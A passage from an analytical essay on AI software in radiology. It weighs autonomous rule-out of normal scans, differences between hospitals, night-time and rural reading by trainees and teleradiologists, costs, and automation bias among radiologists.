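The definition also changes how skilled the radiologists appear. Their reports had a sensitivity of 72.3% in the first study and 87.2% in the second, although both studies used X-rays taken at four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Radiologists often leave harmless old changes out of a report, and under a strict definition each omission counts as a miss. These omissions therefore account for some of the gap between software and radiologists in the first study.

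Nash and colleagues want the profession or regulators to agree on a definition of "normal" before hospitals use such software. They point out that a normal X-ray for a young, healthy person may differ from one for an old patient with chronic lung disease, and that after an operation the reader has to judge whether a change is expected or needs urgent treatment.

Their specificity range, 28% to 67% at sensitivities above 99%, also calls for caution. The second Danish study found a lower specificity, 24.5%, at a sensitivity of 99.9%. The upper end appears to come from a Singapore hospital where sensitivity was 97.6%, according to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*. A hospital that requires 99% sensitivity probably can't count on clearing two-thirds of its normal X-rays.

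### Tests on patients as they arrive

The Danish researchers chose X-rays that radiologists had already reported. Only two of the 11 studies in that review tested software on new X-rays as they came in. One, the Singapore study, covered 20,944 X-rays, and the other covered 575,549 preventive X-rays in Moscow. There, the software cleared 54.8% of the X-rays and missed 290 abnormal ones, for a sensitivity of 99.9%.

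The review's table also lists no false alarms for the Moscow study, which is hard to believe in more than half a million X-rays. The table seems to count an X-ray as truly abnormal whenever the software did not clear it, which would mean that 45% of people at preventive check-ups had abnormal X-rays. The review itself puts the usual figure between 1% and 20%. Its first author, Yuriy Vasilev, also appears to have led the Moscow study, which is another reason to be wary of the review's conclusion that such software is "ready to be implemented in clinical practice".

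More recent projects have kept a human reader. In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a silent trial of Annalise CXR Enterprise (version 2.38) at five hospital sites in the British health service. In a silent trial, the software runs alongside ordinary care without influencing it.

Since January 2025, doctors at a public clinic in Singapore may act on a chest X-ray before a radiologist has reported it if Lunit's INSIGHT CXR classifies it as normal, according to *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*. A radiologist still reports every X-ray by the next day, so the software's result works like a preliminary read, and somebody should notice a mistake within a day.

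### Why results don't carry over between hospitals

Normal reports are wrong more often where more patients are ill, as the invented chest X-ray example showed. Suppose two hospitals each use its software (99% sensitivity, 50% specificity) on 1,000 X-rays, of which 300 are abnormal at the first hospital and 600 at the second.

| | 300 abnormal | 600 abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Normal X-rays reported as normal | 350 | 200 |
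| Abnormal X-rays reported as normal | 3 | 6 |
| All X-rays reported as normal | 353 | 206 |
| Share of those reports that are wrong | 0.8% | 2.9% |

The second hospital saves less work, and its normal reports are more than three times as likely to be wrong.

Real programmes can differ much more than this. The review of chest X-ray studies includes 1.3 million people screened for visas in the United Arab Emirates. Only 1.5% of them had abnormal X-rays, compared with 61% at the Singapore hospital. The software performed similarly in both places, with a sensitivity of 96.2% in the Emirates and 97.6% in Singapore, and a specificity of 72.5% and 69.1%. Yet about one normal result in 1,250 was wrong in the Emirates, and about one in 20 in Singapore.

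*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) covers an emergency sample in which software found only three of four collapsed lungs. Its negative predictive value, the share of its negative results that were correct, was still 99.7% because almost nobody in the sample had the condition. The patient it missed could have been in serious danger. With only four cases, the software's true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between about 19% and 99%. Negative predictive value can also be high despite many missed cases in a large sample. In an Indian study of a million X-rays, software missed a third of the abnormal ones, but 99.9% of its normal results were correct.

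Sensitivity and specificity often vary from place to place, although the discussion so far assumes they don't. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a review of 535 studies of AI in radiology. Where results could be compared, performance fell by an average of 6% on data from outside the original source, and by 44% in the worst case.

Kelly and colleagues connected their program to 12 British sites across two screening services, without letting it affect any woman's care. They had set its threshold using mammograms from 2016 but were now running it on mammograms from 2023. It flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the program's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. In the older data, the program had also flagged more women when the images came from a newer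 model of scanner.

Too many recalls are easy to notice, but if the threshold had been wrong in the other direction, the software would have cleared too many women, and the missed cancers might have taken years to appear. Even the recall rate varied so much from week to week that Kelly and colleagues expect gradual changes in accuracy to be hard to detect. The researchers could also compare the software's decisions with human decisions on the same women, which a hospital that stopped human reading could no longer do.

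### Models that can read any scan

General-purpose models, like those behind ChatGPT, accept almost any image, so in principle they could do much more of a radiologist's job than these narrow programs. But there is far less evidence on how accurate general-purpose or report-drafting models are when no radiologist checks them.

Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues searched for studies in April 2026 and included 21 that compared AI with human readers. Only three tested generative models, which performed worse than specialists on complex tasks. The search probably missed some studies, because it covered only clinical trials in one of its four databases. The results also describe models that companies have since replaced, so they are a poor guide to the best current ones.

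In 2026 Stanford researchers found that general-purpose models gave diagnoses for images they had never received. This casts doubt on some test scores, because a model that can answer without the image may be relying on clues in the wording of the question. Researchers can check for this by running the same test with the images removed. If the score barely falls, the test is a poor measure of how well the model reads scans.

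When MASAI's software failed on 342 mammograms, the staff knew to send them to radiologists. But if an image failed to load and a model with this fault still wrote a plausible report, nobody would have a reason to step in. Before using such a model alone, a hospital would need a separate check that the right scan had arrived.

General-purpose models have done better on written cases. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, GPT-4 scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning, while doctors scored 76% with access to it and 74% without. Newer models have long since overtaken GPT-4. But somebody had already examined the patients in these cases and chosen what to include, so the trial doesn't show that the model could have found the important detail in a scan.

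In live use at Northwestern University, a model that drafts X-ray reports made documentation 15.5% more efficient with no loss of accuracy, according to Morton in *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting*. It also flagged unexpected collapsed lungs. Radiologists worked with the drafts, so the result supports using the model to assist them. Judging how well it would work without them would require knowing how many drafts were wrong before a radiologist corrected them.

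### How much do radiologists miss?

Software can make mistakes and still be as accurate as the radiologists it replaces. Every study in this table measured the radiologists' accuracy, and some also measured the software's.

| Scans | What counted as abnormal | Human readers found | Software found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish chest X-rays (2023) | Any abnormality | 72.3% | 99.1% |
| Danish chest X-rays (2023) | Critical findings | 93.5% | 99.8% |
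| 500 chest X-rays | Findings of a senior radiologist | 80.6% and 82.9% | 96.9% |
| British mammograms | Cancers found within 39 months | 43.7% (first reader) | 54.1% |
| Swedish mammograms | Cancers found at or between screenings | 73.8% (two readers) | Not tested alone |

The rows can't be compared with each other because the researchers counted different things. None of the studies separates daytime reading from night work, when mistakes may be more common. Still, radiologists clearly miss a good deal. In the first Danish study, their reports left out 39 of 597 critical findings. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* shows that radiologists also missed cancers in live screening in Britain. Software flagged 1,345 mammograms for an additional human review, which led to 55 recalls and found 11 additional cancers, or about one for every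 1,000 women screened.

On chest X-rays, the software found more abnormalities than the radiologists partly because it raised many more false alarms. Its specificity in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Automated Detection of Chest X-ray Abnormalities*, a study of 500 X-rays, was 63.9%, compared with 93.2% and 95.5% for the two radiologists. The British mammograms are a fairer comparison because the software found more cancers there with nearly the same specificity as the first reader.

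In the Danish study, the software missed 1% of abnormal X-rays and the radiologists missed 28%, but rule-out would not necessarily make patients safer. Radiologists would still read the 1,399 X-rays that the software did not clear, and these included almost all the abnormalities they had missed. They would probably miss most of them again unless the software's warning made them look harder, which depends on how they treat its results.

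Only the 130 cleared X-rays would go without a human reader, and the software wrongly cleared 10 of them. A radiologist might have missed some of the same abnormalities, so rule-out would have added between 0 and 10 misses. On those X-rays *d* can't be negative, however much better the software's overall sensitivity is. Patients can still benefit from rule-out if they get results faster or if radiologists use the time saved to read the remaining scans more carefully.

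Fully autonomous use would differ because the software would replace the radiologists on every X-ray, including the abnormal ones they now miss. In the Danish sample, *d* would then have been strongly negative. But the software would also have flagged 309 of the 429 normal X-rays as abnormal, and the hospital would have had to follow up all those patients or ignore the results.

For rule-out, the most important number is how many patients with dangerous findings go home without a radiologist reading their scans. The Danish software cleared one X-ray with a critical finding among 1,529 patients, or about 6.5 per 10,000. With only one case, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 36 per 10,000. In the earlier worked example, a few extra misses per 10,000 decided whether patients gained or lost, so a hospital can't tell from a study of this size whether its own patients would be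 better or worse off.

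## What happens at night and in small hospitals?

The accuracy studies compared software with radiologists, but at 2 a.m. the first person to read a scan may be a trainee, a radiologist in another town, or the emergency doctor who ordered it. The number of extra misses, *d*, then depends on how well that person reads scans, and the value of a quick result depends on how long the patient would otherwise wait.

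### Who reads the scan at 2 a.m.?

At Nottingham University Hospitals, a British trauma centre with over 1,300 beds, a radiology trainee reads CT and MRI scans overnight. Doctors treat patients based on that provisional report, and a consultant (a fully qualified specialist) reviews it the next morning. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (Dean, Qadi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two reports for 993 scans from 21 nights in 2022. The consultants disagreed with 144 of the trainees' reports (14.5%). In 56 cases (5.6% of all scans), the disagreement could have changed the patient's treatment, and 18 of those involved critical findings. The morning review caught nearly three potentially important mistakes a night, mostly findings that the trainee hadn't mentioned.

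When Dean and colleagues checked these patients' records two years later, they found no documented harm, possibly because the consultants had corrected the reports in time. *Understanding Radiology Discrepancies* gives similar figures for 1,250 CT scans at another large hospital, where 14% of trainees' reports differed from the final report and 6% differed in a major way. A slower review can come too late. In an example from *Clinical impact of diagnostic imaging discrepancy by radiology trainees*, a patient with a headache goes home after a trainee reads the CT scan as normal, and the final read, up to 36 hours later, reveals bleeding in the brain.

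Hospitals commonly rely on trainees at night. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* (Aquino, Shah and Kaplan, 2025) cites surveys of hospitals that image children, in which 38–43% used trainees alone for at least part of the night. Between 20% and 30% used teleradiology, and a quarter had a dedicated night team.

The figure of about 6% often given as teleradiology's error rate is the rate of major disagreements between the teleradiologist and the hospital's own radiologist, either of whom could have been wrong. *Predictors of diagnostic errors in computed tomography interpretation by emergency physicians* (Shibata, Yonemitsu and colleagues, 2025) takes the figure from an American study of night-time CT scans published in 2010. Follow-up in that study attributed only 8 of the 32 disagreements to errors by the teleradiologist, and one patient was harmed.

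In *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks*, Storjohann, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) tested whether radiologists make more mistakes when they read scans from a distance. On-call radiologists at the university hospital in Greifswald, Germany, read night and weekend CT scans for their own patients and for eight smaller hospitals, and a senior colleague checked every report on the next working day. The check led to clinically important changes in 98 of 1,700 reports for the smaller hospitals (5.8%) and 335 of 5,509 for Greifswald's own patients (6.1%). The same 20 radiologists read both groups' scans, and working from a distance, without the patient's earlier scans, made no measurable difference to their accuracy.

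Commercial services did worse in a British audit of 4,931 emergency abdominal CT scans from 2013. AuntMinnieEurope's *Audit finds high discrepancy rate in teleradiologists' reports* (2016) gives a major discrepancy rate of 8.7% for outside companies' radiologists, 4.6% for hospital trainees and 3.1% for hospital consultants. Among surgical patients, the companies' rate was 12.7%. David Howlett, who led the audit, didn't blame the individual radiologists, many of whom work for a hospital by day and a company at night. He pointed out that they lack patients' records and earlier scans, and often read outside their specialty. Greifswald's remote readers also lacked earlier scans, so reading outside their specialty may matter more. But earlier scans could be more useful for the abdomen than for the head, and head scans were the most common CT scans in the German study.

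At Ealing Hospital in London, an outside company reads the night scans and the hospital's own radiologists read the daytime ones. *Discrepancy Rates in Acute Abdominal CT* (Redman, Ntampakis and colleagues, 2024) compared both sets of reports with what surgeons found when they operated, which is a better test than a second radiologist's opinion. The company's reports were seriously wrong in 4 of 40 cases (10%) and the hospital's own in 7 of 31 (23%). The published rates of 5.6% and 9.9% are too low because the paper divides both counts by all 71 scans. With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. The audit covers only patients who had surgery, so it leaves out anyone who missed surgery because of a falsely reassuring report.

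Where no radiologist is available, the emergency doctor reads the scan and acts on it. Emergency doctors did this at Wakayama Medical University Hospital in Japan in 2019, and a radiologist reviewed the scans within 12 hours, or sooner in critical cases. Shibata and colleagues found that the emergency doctors had misread the CT scans of 158 out of 2,037 patients (7.8%), usually by overlooking something. Because of these mistakes, 52 patients (2.6%) needed a change in treatment or other care. Shibata and colleagues linked none of the mistakes directly to a death, but they didn't measure deaths rigorously. The hospital is rural, but it is a large teaching hospital with three emergency radiologists, so a small hospital might take longer to correct a mistake.

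Emergency doctors and radiologists agreed much less often in an Iranian study, on 68.2% of 170 abdominal CT scans, according to Radiology Business' *Emergency docs advised to exercise caution with solo CT interpretation*. Shibata and colleagues add that 8 of the 54 misreadings led to a patient missing necessary treatment.

| First reader | Scans | Important disagreements or errors | When a radiologist checks |
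|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee in Nottingham | 993 CT and MRI scans | 5.6% | Next morning |
| On-call radiologist in Greifswald, own patients | 5,509 CT scans | 6.1% | Next working day |
| On-call radiologist in Greifswald, eight smaller hospitals | 1,700 CT scans | 5.8% | Next working day |
| Outside company in Britain | Emergency abdominal CT scans | 8.7% | Not always |
| Emergency doctor in Wakayama | CT scans of 2,037 patients | 2.6% | Within 12 hours |

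The researchers counted different things, so the emergency doctors' better results in the last row don't show that they read scans better than radiologists. In Nottingham, researchers counted disagreements that could have influenced treatment, while in Wakayama they counted only those that required a change to the treating doctor's actual plan. Emergency doctors who misread a scan sometimes still choose the right plan for other reasons, such as a physical examination. Shibata and colleagues also left out incidental findings that didn't need urgent care.

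### Tired readers and thinly staffed shifts

Fatigue can affect how well radiologists read scans. Aquino and colleagues describe an experiment in which radiologists looked at 20 bone X-rays at the end of a nine-hour day shift and again at the end of a night shift. After the night shift, they took 36 seconds per case instead of 25, and their diagnoses were less accurate.

The effect looks small in ordinary practice. Aquino and colleagues cite major discrepancy rates of 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and CT, and 0.15% by day and 0.23% overnight for MRI and CT scans of blood vessels. The gap between day and night is only 1 to 8 scans in 10,000. These rates are far below those in the table, presumably because the researchers counted disagreements differently. In Nottingham, the overall discrepancy rate showed no clear trend across the night. It was 18.5% between 2 and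 3 a.m. and 7.6% in the following hour.

Wakayama's emergency doctors also misread scans about equally often by day (7.8% of patients) and at night (7.7%). But 3.0% of night patients needed a change of plan because of a misreading, compared with 1.9% of day patients. After allowing for the type of scan and length of stay, the odds of needing such a change were about twice as high at night. Shibata and colleagues suspect that staffing explains the difference, since one qualified emergency doctor leads the night shift, while two or three work during the day. If they are right, a second opinion at night would help more than a reader that doesn't get tired.

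### What rural executives describe

In April 2026 the American Hospital Association (AHA) brought together rural hospital executives to discuss radiology. A radiology company sponsored the published discussion, AHA's *Keeping Care Local*, and the company's chief executive took part. The discussion is anecdotal but specific.

Shawn Tester runs a hospital in northern Vermont that has relied on one small radiology group for nearly 50 years. The group's head is retiring and will close it at the end of 2026. At the time of the discussion, the hospital had nobody to read its scans after that. Another small hospital in the region had lost its radiologist and hired a large national contractor. The hospital's doctors were unhappy with the service but couldn't find an alternative.

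Marc Augsburger's 18-bed hospital in Edgerton, Wisconsin, had weekly visits from a radiologist. After a company backed by private equity bought its radiology group, the visits came several weeks apart and reports came late. In Wadena, Minnesota, a group of about 30 radiologists covers 11 sites around the clock, but routine reads can take two to three weeks, whereas outpatients on Medicare typically wait hours. Shelly Gompf, an executive in Wadena, said the group had missed the target for turnaround times nine quarters in a row.

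The executives gave no prices, but the AHA says takeovers of radiology groups have led to higher prices, reduced services and suddenly terminated contracts. A hospital can write penalties for late reports into a contract, but they may achieve little during a shortage. Anand Lalaji, who heads the sponsoring company, said groups can keep missing their targets and then leave for better-paid work.

The radiology group at the hospital in Cortez, Colorado, sends its own bills for reading scans, according to the hospital's chief executive, Joe Theine. If software replaced those reads, the hospital would save only what it pays the group beyond what the group collects from those bills, if anything. A hospital in that position would buy software because it can't find a radiologist, and the price of a read would hardly matter.

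Nobody in the discussion proposed leaving scans unread by a radiologist, which Sandra Scott of One Brooklyn Health had agreed to for New York. Gompf's radiologists were testing software that moves abnormal scans up the list, and her main difficulty was persuading doctors with 30 years' experience to trust it. Several executives were at least as worried about finding technologists, because software can't read scans that nobody is available to take. A hospital in Wyoming took nearly three years to hire a technologist for heart ultrasound.

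### Why small hospitals might get the worst of it

Reading at night costs a small hospital more per scan because it spreads the radiologist's cost over fewer scans. If a radiologist costs $2,000 a night, that is about $43 a scan at Nottingham's average of 47 scans, but $400 at a hospital with five. This example also assumes that the software costs $20 a scan, since a small hospital spreads the licence over fewer scans, and that the other figures match the earlier worked example.

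| | Daytime example | Small hospital at night |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a human read | $20 | $400 |
| Cost of a machine read | $2 | $20 |
| Extra misses per 10,000 scans at which patients start to lose | 0.45 | 9.5 |
| Extra misses per 10,000 scans at which the hospital starts to lose | 4.5 | 95 |

When human reading is this expensive, patients as a group can gain from software that is noticeably worse than a radiologist, provided the money saved pays for other care. But the hospital would save money even with software that misses ten times as much as patients should accept. If eleven such hospitals could find one remote radiologist to share, the cost of a read would fall to about $36, and most of the incentive to use such poor software would disappear.

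Somebody also has to test the software on local scans and adjust it, as Kelly and colleagues did with their mammography program. An 18-bed hospital is unlikely to employ anyone who could do this. It would also struggle to notice a fault later, because the comparison of miss rates takes eleven years at 20,000 scans a year and 45 years at 5,000.

A large department has people who can question an odd result. Forty-eight consultants reviewed the Nottingham trainees' reports, and each would have had colleagues to ask. The only doctor on duty in a small emergency department may have nobody to ask before morning.

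The patients are different too. Many accuracy studies used scans from screening programmes or check-ups, where most people are well. Among Wakayama's CT patients, 40% were in the two most urgent categories and a quarter had injuries, so the software would probably be wrong more often there when it called a scan normal. A fifth of the patients had scans of at least three parts of the body, which more than doubled the odds of a mistake that changed their care.

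Those mistakes were also spread around the body. Of the 52 that changed a patient's care, 10 were in the head, 9 in the spine, 7 in the lungs and 5 in blood vessels, with the rest in the abdomen, ribs, limbs and soft tissue. A program that detects only bleeding in the brain could have prevented at most 10 of them, so a hospital that bought one and stopped looking for a night radiologist would leave most of the problem unsolved.

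In an essay from Pew Charitable Trusts, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Samir Rajpurkar argue for software that reads scans, which a company they co-founded develops. Their imagined example also shows how the software could take the place of a radiologist without anyone planning it. A 68-year-old woman has a CT scan at 2:17 a.m. for severe abdominal pain, and the radiologist, who covers three hospitals from home, won't read it until 4 a.m. With their software, the emergency doctor learns a minute after the scan that she has a small, contained tear in the bowel, and starts antibiotics. The radiologist confirms the result at 7 a.m.

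In the story with software, the radiologist reads the scan at 7 a.m. instead of 4 a.m. If the software is right, the patient starts treatment almost two hours earlier and the later reading does her no harm. But if the tear is not contained and she needs an operation, the mistake can last until 7 a.m. The Rajpurkars insist that a radiologist always reviews the result, and concede that no system in use can yet interpret the full range of scans as well as radiologists do. Still, once a preliminary result is available at 2:18, the hospital has less reason to pay someone to read the scan at 4.

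### If there is no radiologist to replace

Most of these objections assume that the hospital could have had a radiologist. If it couldn't, a patient without the software must rely on the emergency doctor's reading or wait. Wakayama's doctors made about two mistakes a week that changed a patient's care. If software had caught half of them straight away, one patient a week would have received the right care up to 12 hours sooner. The emergency doctor would still have looked at every scan, so the software could have added misses only if the doctor abandoned a correct reading because of it. It could also have raised false alarms, which matter when the nearest larger hospital is hours away.

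Software could also help with long queues by moving suspicious scans to the front. As the Royal College of Radiologists points out, reordering a list doesn't shorten it, but the order matters a great deal when the list is three weeks long. A patient in Wadena whose X-ray shows a tumour could get a report on the first day instead of the twentieth, although a patient whose tumour the software missed might wait longer than before.

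Hospitals with no radiologist on site can sometimes send scans to radiologists elsewhere instead of relying on software. Greifswald's radiologists read for eight smaller hospitals as accurately as for their own. Aydin, Ece and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency radiology*, suggest contracts with radiologists in other time zones, who can read night scans during their own daytime. They also say that after the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey, 650 radiologists in the country and abroad joined a remote reading service and reported more than 20,000 CT and MRI scans within 48 hours. Many were volunteers responding to a disaster, and hospitals can't rely on that for routine night cover. But the response shows that remote reading can expand quickly when enough radiologists are willing.

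Tester's hospital in Vermont had no radiologists available, so software there would not replace anyone. Another hospital might have a choice of teleradiology companies but dislike their prices. It could also say that software fills a gap, but the software would replace radiologists who could have read the scans remotely.

### Fracture software in an emergency department

Missed fractures are a common mistake in emergency departments. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, tested a program called BoneView at Semmelweis University in Budapest. In November 2023 radiologists read emergency X-rays without BoneView, and the researchers later ran it on the same X-rays. In February 2024 radiologists could look at its results when they wanted. A specialist in bone imaging decided which fractures were real.

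| | Share of fractures found | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| November: software alone | 87.8% | 94.0% |
| November: radiologists without software | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| February: software alone | 93.5% | 94.6% |
| February: radiologists free to use software | 90.0% | 96.7% |

Having the software available made no clear difference to how many fractures radiologists found. In February it detected 57 fractures that they missed, even though they could have looked at its results, and it missed 37 that they found. Nobody recorded how often the radiologists opened the results, so they may have overruled the software on those 57 fractures or never looked at its results.

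Gurabi and colleagues say that the software became more effective once it was part of routine work. This is hard to believe, because the software gives the same result on an X-ray whether or not a radiologist can see that result. The fractures in February were probably easier for the software to detect, or the specialist judged them differently. The November figures, which show radiologists and software doing about equally well, are therefore as good a guide as the February ones. When the researchers counted patients instead of individual fractures, the software's small lead in February almost disappeared (95.6% against 95.1%).

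A small hospital could reasonably conclude that such software finds fractures in the limbs, trunk and lower spine about as well as radiology trainees whose reports a specialist checks. The program can't analyse the skull, face or neck, where a missed fracture can be especially dangerous. At Geneva University Hospitals, it matched specialists on most foot and ankle fractures but did worse on the hardest injuries, according to Morton (2026), in *ECR*.

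All the readers in the Budapest study worked in radiology, so it doesn't include the comparison a small hospital most needs. AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* describes a study that comes closer. Twelve clinicians, including emergency doctors, read X-rays with and without fracture software at academic hospitals in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and the software helped them identify fractures correctly. Gurabi and colleagues cite a study of everyday practice in which human readers, including emergency doctors, did better than software alone. Both results support giving the software to emergency doctors rather than letting it report alone.

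### An emergency service with no radiologist

In the Algarve, in southern Portugal, general practitioners often staff the small emergency services, and the radiologists all work at the central hospital. *When the Diaphragm Deceives* (Miravent, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes an 87-year-old man who came to one of these services after three days of breathlessness. The staff took a chest X-ray and ran it through Lunit's INSIGHT CXR, the program that Singapore's clinics use. No radiologist ever read the X-ray.

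The software flagged fluid around both lungs, with a score of 97% on the left and 77% on the right. The fluid on the right had collected under the lung, where it looks like a raised diaphragm and is easy to miss. A radiographer trained in ultrasound checked and found more fluid there than the X-ray had suggested. The doctor treated the man's breathing and advised a transfer to a larger hospital, but he refused.

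Miravent and colleagues think many human readers would have missed the fluid on the right, so the software probably improved this man's care. It also flagged possible consolidation, in which fluid or pus fills the lung's air spaces, with a score of 44%, although they describe the X-ray as having no patch of it. Someone had to decide which warnings to follow up, and a person who could do an ultrasound scan happened to be on duty. If the software had found nothing on the right, the radiographer might never have looked there. A single case can't show how often the software misses something at such a service.

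### Do poorer hospitals already get a lower standard?

The best evidence on harm comes from the British audit of human readers. The auditors judged that 51 of the 4,931 patients (1%) had come to harm after a major discrepancy in the first report. Of these, 24 had surgery late and 8 had surgery they didn't need. Harm was significantly more likely after a report from an outside company than after one from a hospital consultant. The scans were abdominal CTs from 2013, which are among the harder scans to read, so the size of the difference may not apply to other scans or to teleradiology today.

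Storjohann and colleagues couldn't follow their patients because German data-protection rules required them to delete the records. None of these studies compared patients' outcomes in small and large hospitals, or tested software reading scans alone at night. So there is no direct evidence on whether unchecked software would help or harm patients at night or in small hospitals, where there is the most reason to use it.

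Unequal access to human readers already exists. Aydin and colleagues report that hospitals without a university link use more teleradiology for emergencies, because they have no trainees and few radiologists will work rural nights. The executives also describe three-week waits and absent radiologists. The inequality doesn't always favour large hospitals, though. Augsburger said that patients drive 45 minutes to Edgerton for scans because nearby university hospitals have waits of four to six months for an MRI or a heart stress test.

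A system in which richer hospitals keep radiologists and poorer ones rely on software alone is still mostly a prediction. The Mayo Clinic, a rich institution, has kept hiring radiologists, but American hospitals can't legally rely on software alone until the FDA clears autonomous radiology software. The closest example is the Algarve, where the central hospital has radiologists and outlying services have software and a general practitioner. But the general practitioner still examined the patient and the X-ray, and had to do so without any help before the software arrived.

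## Does a radiologist's sign-off still catch errors when reading gets faster?

An American hospital must keep a radiologist, but it can pay for less of the radiologist's time. Once software drafts the report, the radiologist's signature meets the rules whether they looked at the scan for three minutes or twenty seconds. Under the earlier decision rule, the hospital saves part of the fee *f* without removing anyone, and the extra misses *d* may gradually increase as the human check gets shorter.

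Northwestern University's drafting tool for X-rays gives an idea of the numbers. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, found that radiologists took 189 seconds per report without a draft and 160 with one. That comes to 152 X-rays in eight uninterrupted hours, or 180 with drafts. If the department raises its target to 180, radiologists can still keep up. But some of them saved as much as 40%, according to Physics World, and a manager might set the target with the fastest people in mind. At 220 X-rays a day, the average radiologist gets 131 seconds for each, 29 fewer than the job takes with a draft. Since the text already looks finished, those seconds will probably come out of the time spent on the image. (iKang, which also raised its radiologists' workload, penalises errors and rewards accuracy.)

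More accurate software can hide a decline in radiologists' vigilance. Suppose AI drafts contain an important error in 4% of scans and radiologists catch 80% of those errors, so 0.8% of final reports are wrong. A later version errs in only 1% of scans, but radiologists have come to trust it and catch just 30% of its errors, so 0.7% of final reports are still wrong. Patients gain almost nothing, even though the software makes a quarter as many errors. Radiologists now correct 3 scans in 1,000, but would correct 8 if they still caught 80% of errors. A hospital that measured the benefit of human review at this point would find it small, and could cite that as a reason to drop the review.

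These catch rates are invented. Whether real catch rates fall as radiologists come to trust the software depends partly on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own examination would have contradicted it.

### What readers do when the software is wrong

The best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, supposedly from a new AI product but actually written by the researchers. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports the results.

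| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. But the table has no column for reading without a suggestion, so some of the gap may reflect help from correct suggestions rather than harm from wrong ones. The 30% error rate is also very high, and radiologists would probably learn to distrust a real product that was wrong that often. One that was wrong once in a hundred scans might make them less watchful than these volunteers were.

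Later experiments found smaller effects. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the false marks and in 7 with them. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. False alarms like these worry the patient and lead to another test. An AI draft that wrongly reports a scan as normal is more dangerous, because nothing on the screen prompts a second look.

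A wrong AI suggestion can also change a doctor's plan for the patient even when the doctor reads the scan correctly. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with trainees in breast imaging, the trainees sometimes graded a case correctly despite a wrong AI estimate. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed their plan to fit the estimate. A supervisor who checked only the grades would have missed these changes.

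AI feedback can mislead people even after they have committed to an answer. Participants in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* interpreted X-rays first and then saw the AI's verdict. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points where the AI was right and fell by 4.8 where it was wrong. On these figures, the feedback raises overall accuracy if the AI is right more than only about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points to wrong feedback, the threshold is about 42%. But overall accuracy counts a missed disease and a false alarm equally. Although the students improved on average, they did 3.4 points worse on the X-rays that showed disease.

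### Five years with a blood-clot detector

Experiments use small sets of scans and readers who know they are being watched. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) instead examines 117,063 CT scans from routine work at an American hospital system that introduced detection software between 2019 and 2022. The scans were for suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. When the software flags a clot, it moves the scan up the reading list and shows the radiologist a heat map of the suspicious area.

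Radiologists rejected about 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% in the second. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them so carefully. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say they can't tell which, because they have no independent verdict on whether each patient had a clot. Careless acceptance might increase the number of diagnoses, but the increase would be hard to spot. If the software flagged a tenth of scans throughout, the fall in rejections would add nearly 2 diagnoses per 100 scans, while the monthly rate swings between 7 and 14 per 100.

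When the software found nothing, radiologists agreed 97% of the time. They could agree this often without deferring to it, since nine scans in ten show no clot. In 1.6% of all scans, or about one in 60, radiologists diagnosed a clot the software hadn't flagged. These made up roughly 15% of all the clots they diagnosed, so human reading was still adding diagnoses years after the software arrived. Some of these diagnoses may have been wrong. Of the patients with these diagnoses who had another scan within 30 days, 54% had no clot according to both the radiologist and the software, though treatment can also clear a clot in that time.

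By the end of the period, the median radiologist rejected none of the software's flags in a year, while some rejected half. The check a hospital gets on its software therefore depends heavily on who is on duty. The time of day mattered less. Radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags on night shifts and 18.5% on day shifts, a difference that could be due to chance.

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also report that each radiologist's monthly volume of these scans nearly doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, with no change in patients' death rates. This offers only limited reassurance. These scans are a small part of a radiologist's workload, and the increase may reflect changes in staffing or in demand for scans rather than the software. Nobody measured how long radiologists looked at each scan. Death rates are also an insensitive measure of reading errors, because only one scan in ten shows a clot and most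 patients with clots survive with treatment.

### Why accurate predictions didn't help 227 radiologists

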